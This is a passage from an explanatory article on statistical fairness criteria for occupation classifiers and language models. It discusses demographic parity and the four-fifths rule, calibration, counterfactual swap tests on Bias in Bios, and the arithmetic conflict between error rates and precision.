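| Phi3.5-mini | 67.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 24.7% |
| Phi4-mini | 65.0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 24.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.7% | 22.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 25.7% |
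| Gemma3-1B | 49.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.1% | 28.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| *Perfect classifier* | 100% | about 23.1% |
| *"Professor" for everyone* | 30.0% | 0% |

SmolLM2-1.7B has by far the smallest gap, at 13.3%, but it is right about only 28.7% of people. Labelling everyone a professor would be slightly more accurate and have no gap. A low gap can therefore come from a classifier that barely distinguishes between occupations. But poor classification doesn't guarantee a low gap. SmolLM2-360M is the least accurate model, and its gap is about the same as a perfect classifier's.

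Kher and colleagues score each model by its accuracy minus λ times its gap, where the user picks the weight λ. Gemma2-9B has the best score up to a λ of about 2.8, and Qwen3-8B from there to about 5.1. Above that, SmolLM2-1.7B scores best, so a user who cared only about parity would choose a model that is wrong about 71% of people.

The gaps are more informative when compared with 23.1%, the TV distance between the true distributions for women and men, than with zero. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds makes the same mistakes at the same rates for women and men in each occupation. Because these mistakes change both true distributions in the same way, they can't increase the TV distance between them, although the gap for a single occupation can still grow, as in the surgeon example. A model with a TV gap clearly above 23.1% must therefore be treating women and men in the same occupation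 differently. Sampling error is about half a point, so this conclusion is doubtful for Gemma2-9B but safe for Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo2-7B, whose gaps are around 28%.

Large differences in TPR can still occur when the gap is at or below 23.1%, because different mistakes can cancel out. The comparison also requires the true occupations, so an auditor who makes it loses the main practical advantage of parity.

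### Selection rates in the law

Anti-discrimination law often starts from a comparison similar to parity. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, where an employer's neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971.

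The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is below 0.8. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4. Courts have questioned the cut-off since the 1980s and also consider whether a difference is statistically significant.

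Because the rule uses a ratio, it can rank cases differently from a parity gap. Suppose an employer contacted everyone whom Llama labelled a physician in the audit by Biswas and colleagues. The ratio of women's rate to men's would be 42.3 / 57.1, or 0.74. For teachers, the ratio of men's rate to women's would be 3.5 / 9.8, or 0.36. Teachers are the "near-fair" case by difference, but they fail the four-fifths rule by much more than physicians do. (This is only an illustration, since the legal test compares people who applied for a job.)

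A low ratio isn't illegal in itself. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. For example, a hospital can consider only nurses for nursing jobs. The worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and affect the group less. Demographic parity has no exception for justified differences.

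Employers also can't adjust the results until the rates match. A 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits them from using different cut-off scores for women and men on employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighter promotion exam because too few black and Hispanic candidates passed. If a tool that employers use to screen applicants had a lower threshold for labelling women as surgeons, the developer who set it could face a similar challenge.

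Federal enforcement has weakened. On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules and to remove them from regulations. The order didn't change Title VII or the court decisions, so workers can still sue. By October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* reported in July 2026 that the administration also wants to end the yearly reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers send to the EEOC. Without these reports, outsiders would have less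 data for checking who gets which jobs.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is closer to demographic parity. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor reports an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, and it requires no information about who was qualified. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a recruiter who uses an occupation classifier to search the web for surgeons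 seems to fall outside the law.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take measures to prevent and reduce those biases, and provide for human oversight. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion or a minimum ratio, so a developer could choose to measure parity, TPR gaps or something else. As adopted in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. EU equality law separately prohibits neutral-looking practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them.

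## The case for predictions that are equally reliable for men and women

A recruiter who sees the label "surgeon" needs to know how likely it is to be right. A true-positive rate (TPR) doesn't directly help, because the recruiter doesn't know what the person actually does. Predictive parity and calibration within groups both require the label to be equally likely to be right for women and men.

Predictive parity applies to labels:

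P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, women) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, men)

Each side of the equation is the label's precision for one gender. The hypothetical classifier for software engineers fails this test because its label is correct less often for women than for men.

Calibration within groups applies to probabilities. If s is the probability that the classifier gives to occupation y, the criterion requires, for every value p:

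P(Y = y | s = p, women) = P(Y = y | s = p, men) = p

Suppose a classifier's output is "surgeon, 70%" for 100 women and 400 men. The table shows two ways this could turn out.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given "surgeon, 70%" | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Actual surgeons, if calibrated within groups | 70 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Actual surgeons, if calibrated only overall | 50 (50%) | 300 (75%) | 350 (70%) |

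In the last row, 70% is correct for the 500 people together, but it is too high for the women and too low for the men. A developer who checks calibration only on the whole dataset would miss this.

### One standard for everyone

These criteria became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants for their risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, in one Florida county, 44.9% of black defendants with no later arrest had been scored as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The program's makers replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of rearrest in both groups. Both statements can be true, because this property, called calibration, usually conflicts with equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ.

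Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that calibration is the criterion that matters, though he doesn't defend the use of COMPAS. He starts from the decision that follows a prediction. Suppose a recruiter gains b by contacting a surgeon and loses c by contacting anyone else. At probability p, contacting someone is worthwhile if p × b is more than (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c / (b + c)

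If a wasted approach loses twice what a successful one gains, the cut-off is a two-thirds chance of success. When the gains and losses are the same for women and men, fairness requires the same cut-off for both. But if a predicted 70% means an actual 50% for women and 75% for men, the recruiter is unknowingly applying different cut-offs and accepting weaker evidence for women. If the error ran the other way, women would need stronger evidence than men to be approached.

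Miscalibration can also damage trust. A recruiter who learns that the scores are too high for women has reason to discount them, and may then discount accurate scores too.

### Clear and ambiguous biographies

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that error rates are a poor test of whether everyone faces the same standard, because a group's error rates also depend on how clear-cut its cases are.

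Some surgeons' biographies describe the operations they perform. Others mention only a hospital, a degree and a teaching post, which could equally describe a physician. Suppose a pool contains 200 women and 200 men, each group half surgeons and half physicians. The women's biographies are more often ambiguous. The classifier's probabilities are calibrated for both genders, and it labels everyone above 50% a surgeon.

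| Biography | Probability of "surgeon" | Women (surgeons among them) | Men (surgeons among them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a surgeon's | 90% | 20 (18) | 80 (72) |
| Ambiguous, more like a surgeon's | 60% | 80 (48) | 20 (12) |
| Ambiguous, more like a physician's | 40% | 80 (32) | 20 (8) |
| Clearly a physician's | 10% | 20 (2) | 80 (8) |
| Total | | 200 (100) | 200 (100) |

The classifier finds 84 of the 100 male surgeons but 66 of the 100 female ones, a TPR gap of −18 points. The false-positive rate (FPR) is 16% for men and 34% for women. Yet the base rates are equal, the probabilities are accurate, and the same cut-off applies to everybody.

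A decision-maker's standard is visible in how they treat people close to the cut-off. A true-positive rate also counts people far from the cut-off, so it changes with the mix of easy and hard cases even when the standard stays the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The developer could close the gap without changing the men's results by labeling 45 of the 80 women with a 40% probability of being surgeons as "surgeon". This would correctly label 18 more female surgeons and mislabel 27 physicians. Men with the same 40% probability would still be labeled "physician", so the classifier would treat women and men differently even when the evidence for them was equally strong.

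The objection also applies to predictive parity. In the example, 84% of the men labelled as surgeons are surgeons, compared with 66% of the women. The classifier satisfies only one of these criteria, calibration.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates encourages developers to collect better data. They built a model of violent reoffending from the Florida data and measured how well it ranked defendants by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, but the FPR was much higher for black defendants. They could equalise the FPRs by discarding information about black defendants until the model's score for them fell to 0.57.

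This reply is weaker in the surgeon example, where the women's TPR is low because the classifier has less information about them. Better information would raise it. Everyone in the pool already has an occupation, so a probability of 60% reflects the classifier's uncertainty about the text. A biography that is ambiguous to a classifier that counts words may be clear to a language model that recognises a surgical fellowship. The gap can therefore accurately reflect the evidence the classifier was able to use, even if the developer could reduce it.

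### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, extends the argument with a thought experiment. He reasons that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.

Each person in the experiment randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or B. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's probability of heads, and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

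Hedden then picks a particular set of coins for each room and supposes that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted share | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm violates equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, although the base rates are equal. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers. The exception is calibration within groups, which it satisfies because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

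His conclusion concerns only unfairness in the sense of treating individuals worse because of their group. He accepts that a violation can be evidence of such treatment, that calibration may not be enough for fairness, and that a fair algorithm can have bad effects that justify changing it. He also concedes that room membership, unlike gender, has no history of oppression and doesn't influence the features an algorithm uses. An auditor can therefore accept his argument and still investigate a low TPR for female surgeons.

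### The student who wants to switch groups

Long's main argument uses the example of a teacher who grades papers from two discussion groups. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. Group 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Group 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Group 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in Group 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is correct 80% of the time in both groups.

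So 2 of the 20 A papers in Group 1 wrongly get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in Group 2 (40%). Filbert, whose A paper got a B in Group 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Group 1. Long thinks he is mistaken, since the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way there. His argument has three steps:

1. A higher error rate in Filbert's group doesn't give him a reason to wish he belonged to the other group.
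2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long treats a B as the positive result, presents this as an argument against equal FPRs, and says similar arguments apply to false negatives. If an A is the positive result instead, the same numbers give TPRs of 90% and 60%.

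The teacher's As are also less reliable in Group 2. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in Group 1 but only 6 of 10 in Group 2, so predictive parity fails for As, although it holds for Bs. The argument depends less on equal reliability than on the claim that Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in either group.

That claim may be false for a female surgeon. If the classifier uses only the operations she describes, she has nothing to gain from being in the men's group. But if it counts "she" as evidence against "surgeon", the same biography would score higher for "surgeon" with "he", and she has the reason that Filbert lacks.

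Calibration can require the classifier to use gender in this way. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. They therefore favour using gender in the score. The same problem appears in the last row of the first table in this section's example, where texts that describe a surgeon 70% of the time overall do so only 50% of the time when they are about women. To calibrate that classifier without more information, the developer would have to let it give women, including those who are surgeons, a lower probability than men for otherwise identical texts. Hedden recognises this conflict and is inclined to give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

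Long does allow different cut-offs when mistakes harm one group more than another. This leaves room for De-Arteaga and colleagues' concern that a lower TPR for a minority in an occupation further shrinks its share. If overlooking a female surgeon does more harm than overlooking a male one, because it also entrenches the imbalance, the recruiter could justifiably contact women at a lower predicted probability of being a surgeon than men. But a cut-off justified by this greater harm need not make the TPRs equal.

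### Replies in defence of error rates

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity bears on what people should believe, while fairness mostly concerns how they act. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has rabies and still recommend treatment, because a missed case is fatal. Similarly, knowing that a label is equally reliable for two groups doesn't settle whether its mistakes are fair to them.

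Her example is a medical test with almost the same precision for two invented groups, 75% for Greens and 76% for Blues. It detects the disease in 91% of sick Greens but only 42% of sick Blues. A doctor can trust a positive result about equally in both groups, yet most sick Blues get a negative result and could go untreated. Similarly, when a search overlooks female surgeons, it doesn't help them that the labels given to other women are reliable.

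Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate across groups, because it seems to show how a system weighs one kind of mistake against the other. She accepts the point about infra-marginality, so she treats unequal ratios as a reason to check for biased data or compounded injustice, not as proof of unfairness. Her measure would miss the problem in the surgeon example, where women have more errors of both kinds but the ratio is 1 for each gender.

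Other replies question whether coins are a good model for people. *People are not coins* (Viganò and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes predictions based on data about one individual from predictions based on data about similar people. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a classifier's 60% is the share of similar biographies that belonged to surgeons. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper argues that the criteria Hedden rejects may be necessary for some of the most widely used systems, though not for every system.

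The difference matters because some people can supply better evidence than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes David Gray Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", in which disadvantaged people lack the features that would set them apart from the rest of their group. It also describes Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could make it more accurate for them without unreasonably harming predictions for others. By that test, the surgeon classifier is unfair if a better model could classify the women's ambiguous biographies more accurately without making predictions much worse for the men.

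In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the claim that calibrated scores mean the same for everyone. Suppose 100 women receive "surgeon, 70%" and 70 of them are surgeons. If 60 work at universities and 48 of those are surgeons, the true share is 80% for them and 55% for the other 40. The score is calibrated for women but not for women at universities, and a woman at a university belongs to both groups. Only a perfect classifier can be calibrated for every group, because the people any other classifier gets wrong also form a group. Supporters of calibration therefore need to explain why gender is the grouping that matters. Hu thinks other group criteria, including equal error rates, face the same difficulty, so her argument doesn't favour equal TPRs over calibration.

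Calibration is also easy to satisfy with a bad classifier. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Similarly, 1.1% of the women in Bias in Bios are surgeons, so an occupation classifier that ignored women's biographies and gave every woman a 1.1% chance of being a surgeon would be calibrated for women but would never find a female surgeon.

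### Checking reliability on biographies

In the main audits of biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues concentrated on gaps in true-positive rates, while Biswas and colleagues and Kher and colleagues concentrated on predicted shares. Neither measure shows whether a language model's 70% probability is equally reliable for women and men.

The shares do limit how high precision can be. In the healthcare audit by Biswas and colleagues, Llama labelled more men as physicians than there were male physicians, so at least 24% of those labels were wrong, even if it found every male physician. For women, the same calculation gives at least 4%. These are minimums, so the actual error rates could be closer together or further apart.

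A direct test of calibration requires the model's probabilities and people's true occupations. The auditor groups people who received similar probabilities, then compares the share of women in each group who hold the occupation with the share of men who do. With 100 women in the group around 70%, chance can move the women's share by about 9 points in either direction, so the test is imprecise for small occupations. An overall error rate, such as the Census Bureau's figure of about 6%, can't replace this test because it could combine a lower rate for one gender with a higher rate for the other.

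## The case for giving the same answer when gender cues are swapped

Suppose a biography says, "She trained in Boston and repairs heart valves in children", and a classifier labels its subject a physician. When an auditor changes "she" to "he", the label becomes "surgeon". Both versions describe the same work, so the pronoun must have changed the label. This is a counterfactual swap test, in which an auditor changes only the name or the pronouns in a text and checks whether the prediction changes.

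Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a formal version. Let f(x) be the score that a classifier gives to text x, and let x′ be a copy of x with the identity words exchanged:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every text x and every permitted copy x′

If the tolerance ε is zero, both versions must get exactly the same score. A looser version requires only the same label.

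The requirement that a classifier give the same answer when gender cues are swapped doesn't depend on how many women and men hold an occupation, and an auditor can test it without knowing anyone's true occupation. The test also checks the claim behind Long's argument about Filbert, that the result would have been the same in the other group.

Some swaps should change the classifier's answer. Garg and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic comments, where "That's so gay" is arguably an insult and "That's so straight" is not. This is less of a problem for occupation classifiers, because changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography doesn't change the person's job.

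### From fictitious résumés to biographies

The test derives from field experiments on hiring. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* reports one that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan ran in 2001 and 2002. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names.

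Employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in survey data may look different to an employer. Earlier experiments sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the names were unrelated to qualifications and they could attribute the difference in callbacks to the name alone.

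An auditor can control the comparison even more tightly with a classifier than with an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but a classifier can process both versions of every biography separately, so the auditor can compare its answers on two texts that differ only in their gender cues.

Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a name only suggests race, and that some employers may not notice it. Swapping first names to test for gender bias has the same weakness, because a first name only suggests gender, and it may also suggest race, age or social class. Pronouns are a more direct cue of gender.

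### Swaps in the 2019 study

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the résumé experiment as the model for their test. They removed the first names from the 99,335 biographies in their test set and swapped the other gender indicators, such as "she" and "he". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network.

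The altered biographies swapped the pronouns and also left out the first names, so these percentages may include predictions that changed because a name was missing.

The researchers also looked for biographies that the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. These are the occupation pairs with the highest percentages:

| Subject | Wrong label before the swap | Correct label after the swap | Percentage |
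|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Model | Rapper | 14.7% |
| Women | Teacher | Pastor | 8.5% |
| Women | Professor | Software engineer | 6.5% |
| Women | Professor | Surgeon | 4.8% |
| Women | Physician | Surgeon | 3.8% |
| Men | Attorney | Paralegal | 7.1% |
| Men | Architect | Interior designer | 4.7% |
| Men | Professor | Dietitian | 4.3% |
| Men | Photographer | Interior designer | 3.5% |
| Men | Teacher | Yoga teacher | 3.3% |

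In all ten pairs, the person's gender makes up a larger share of the occupation the classifier wrongly predicted than of the person's actual occupation. For example, the classifier mistook some female rappers for models, but not when their biographies used male pronouns.

De-Arteaga and colleagues define the 14.7% as a share of the female rappers whom the classifier gets right only after the swap. But the test set has only about 34 female rappers, and 5 out of 34 is 14.7%, so the figure may be a share of all of them. Either way, it is based on about five biographies at most.

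### Hundreds of names on the same biographies

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on four open language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They chose 470 American first names across four racial and ethnic groups, ranging from names almost always given to men to names almost always given to women.

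For each of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, they sampled 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, with names and pronouns removed. They then put each of the 470 names into each biography and asked the model for the person's occupation. This took 28 × 270 × 470 = 3,553,200 prompts per model.

Each name therefore has its own TPR for each occupation. If a model recognises 180 of the 270 dietitians when they are all called Bonnie, Bonnie's TPR for dietitians is 66.7%. Every name appears in the same 270 biographies, so differences in how women and men write about themselves can't affect the comparison.

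An and colleagues summarise the results with a bias coefficient:

bias coefficient for occupation y = correlation, across the 470 names, between how feminine a name is and its TPR for y

They measure femininity by the percentage of people with the name who are female in US Social Security records, grouped into ten bands. A positive coefficient means that the model tends to recognise people in the occupation more often when they have feminine names, and a negative one means the reverse. These are the results for five occupations:

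| Occupation | Women's share | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Nurse | 90.9% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Professor | 45.1% | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Pastor | 24.1% | −0.55 | −0.70 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Llama and Mistral follow the stereotypes closely for dietitians, nurses and pastors. The pattern is much weaker in OLMo and Phi. With 470 names, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.09 in either direction, so the smallest correlations are weak evidence of stereotyping.

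One of the biographies describes a sports enthusiast who writes daily devotional books for fans, and its correct label is "pastor". Llama gives that label when the subject is called Luis, Logan or Jerre, but answers "journalist" when the name is Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete.

The bias coefficient measures how consistently TPRs rise or fall with femininity, but not by how much. In the published plots for Llama, the TPRs of individual names range from roughly 55% to 70% for dietitians and from 70% to 85% for pastors. Squaring the coefficients shows that femininity accounts for about 46% of the variation for dietitians and 30% for pastors. The rest must come from other properties of the names or from noise.

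Some of the edited texts also contradict themselves. One dietitian's biography mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", and Llama changes its label to "personal trainer" when the subject is called Duc or Hunter. The model may be reacting partly to the contradiction between a masculine name and the rest of the biography.

The four models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and An and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

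### Would any edit change the answer?

A language model may change its answer after any edit, even one that has nothing to do with gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not strong evidence of bias.

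They therefore recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. They also recommend looking at probabilities as well as labels. If a swap lowers the probability of "surgeon" from 95% to 85%, the label stays the same, so counting changed labels would not reveal the effect.

The direction of a change in predictions also helps to separate bias from noise. Yang and colleagues code a swap as +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, then test whether the probabilities move consistently with the sign. In Bias in Bios, they found a clear directional effect of gender, so noise alone doesn't explain the result for biographies. The bias coefficient has a similar advantage, because random sensitivity to wording would make the TPRs of the 470 names vary, but not systematically with the names' femininity.

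### When the cue is informative

A classifier may fail the test because the gender cue makes its predictions more accurate. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, calculate the size of this effect for a choice between two labels. They assume that gender appears only in names and pronouns, and that the rest of the text depends only on the occupation. Under these assumptions, an accurate classifier multiplies the odds of "surgeon" over "physician" by

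P(gender | surgeon) / P(gender | physician)

In Bias in Bios, women are 14.8% of the surgeons and 49.4% of the physicians. "She" therefore multiplies the odds of "surgeon" versus "physician" by 14.8 / 49.4, or 0.30, and "he" multiplies them by 85.2 / 50.6, or 1.68. If the rest of a biography puts the chance of "surgeon" at 50%, "she" lowers it to 23% and "he" raises it to 63%.

A classifier that uses the pronoun in this way will be right more often than one that ignores it. But it will label female surgeons with ambiguous biographies as physicians, because most other surgeons are men. Defenders of the swap test must accept some loss of accuracy to prevent this. The case for accepting it is strong when the classifier helps a recruiter find individuals, because no one can tell from the pronoun what a particular woman does at work.

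### Passing the test with a large TPR gap

The assumption that gender shows only in names and pronouns is often false. Women and men in the same occupation may describe different parts of their work, and a swap test can't detect the effect of those differences. The following invented example has 100 female and 100 male surgeons:

| Operations mentioned in the biography | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
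|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 40 | 70 |
| One | 30 | 20 |
| None | 30 | 10 |

Classifier A ignores pronouns and labels people as surgeons if they mention at least one operation. Classifier B requires women to mention one operation but men to mention two.

| | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | TPR gap | Labels changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 70% | 90% | −20 points | 0 of 200 |
| Classifier B | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50 of 200 |

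Classifier A gives the same answer whenever gender cues are swapped, yet it misses three times as many women as men. Classifier B satisfies equal opportunity for surgeons but applies different standards to women and men. If the pronouns were swapped, 30 of the women would lose the label and 20 of the men would gain it.

The result in the 2019 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues was close to the first case. A classifier that receives only scrubbed biographies passes the pronoun swap because the pronouns have been removed. Scrubbing reduced the TPR gaps in the study, but the gaps for some occupations remained very large.

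Garg and colleagues saw the two measures move in opposite directions when they replaced 35 identity words, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with a single placeholder in their toxicity classifier. For non-toxic comments, the average difference in score between versions with different identity words fell from 0.140 to 0, but the average TPR gap between the groups mentioned in the comments rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points. For identity words outside the list, the average difference in score barely changed, falling from 0.091 to 0.090. Similarly, a classifier that passes a test on "she" and "he" may still react to "mother" or "husband".

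German job titles are an example closer to Classifier B, because most have a masculine and a feminine form. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) tested 39 such pairs, including "Autor" and "Autorin" (author), on five embedding models that shortlist official occupation codes for survey answers. The two forms received different lists of five codes in 54% to 82% of the pairs, depending on the model and the reference text.

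Accuracy often differed much less. IBM's model included the correct code about half the time and was mostly balanced between masculine and feminine titles. OpenAI's model was up to 18 points more accurate on feminine titles, but that is a difference of only seven out of 39 titles. A failed swap therefore doesn't show whether one gender gets worse results overall.

### Changing the words or changing the person

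De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two questions. The first, which a swap test answers, is which occupation the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's indicators. The second is which it would predict if the subject were the other gender. They call the second question "arguably more interesting", but say that answering it would require changing everything else that correlates with gender. If a female surgeon had been born a man, she might have trained elsewhere, chosen another speciality or described her achievements more boldly, but the swap test holds all of that fixed.

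The original theory of counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues published in 2017, addresses the second question. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives its condition as

P(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the person's gender, Z is what we observe about them, and Ŷₐ is the prediction they would have received if their gender had been a. The condition must hold for every outcome o. For language models, the paper instead uses a simpler comparison between prompts that differ only in demographic information.

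*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries both approaches on tabular data. The first changes only the sensitive attribute in each record. In the second, a language model also changes whatever else it identifies as influenced by that attribute. The second approach comes closer to changing the person, but its results depend on what the language model treats as an effect of gender.

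Those beliefs would be a particular problem in occupation classification, because gender can influence which job a person takes. A language model might rewrite a female nurse's biography as that of a male surgeon, on the assumption that she would have become a surgeon if she had been a man. The correct label for the new version would then be "surgeon", and a classifier that gave both versions the same answer would be wrong about at least one of them.

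## Which criteria can be satisfied together

If women and men hold an occupation at different rates, a classifier generally can't have equal true-positive rates for both groups, assign equally reliable labels to both, and predict the occupation for the same share of each, all at once. This follows from arithmetic, so using a better language model doesn't remove the conflict.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 50% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses. For each gender, a classifier recognises 80% of the nurses and wrongly labels 5% of the non-nurses as nurses, so it satisfies equalized odds.

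| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 500 | 50 |
| Nurses with the label "nurse" | 400 | 40 |
| Other people with the label "nurse" | 25 | 47.5 |
| Precision | 94.1% | 45.7% |
| Predicted share | 42.5% | 8.75% |

(Counts that include half a person are averages.) The "nurse" label is right for nearly all the women who get it but wrong for more than half of the men who do, even though the classifier's error rates are no higher for men. This happens because only 50 of the 1,000 men are nurses, so the men wrongly labeled as nurses outnumber those correctly labeled.

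### From error rates to precision

In a group of N people with base rate p, the classifier correctly gives the label to p × N × TPR people and wrongly gives it to (1 − p) × N × FPR. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Dividing correct labels by wrong ones gives a simpler version:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

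For women the right-hand side is 1 × 16, so there are 16 correct labels for every wrong one. For men it is 1/19 × 16, or 0.84 correct labels for every wrong one. If women and men have the same TPR and FPR, the last factor is the same for both, so their precision can match only if their base rates do. Chouldechova (2017) used an equivalent equation to show this conflict between the three rates in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

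There are two exceptions. A classifier that never labels a nurse correctly has a TPR of zero for both genders, and its precision is either zero or undefined. A classifier with no false positives has a precision of 100% for both genders, even if it misses 20% of the nurses of each gender. In that case, 16.7% of the women without the label are nurses, compared with 1.0% of the men, so the absence of the label is less reliable for women. If the label and its absence must each be equally reliable for both genders, the only exception is perfect prediction.

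Chouldechova applied the equation to the dispute over COMPAS. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At any cut-off where precision is equal for the two groups, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The makers of COMPAS could not have equalised both error rates without losing equal precision.

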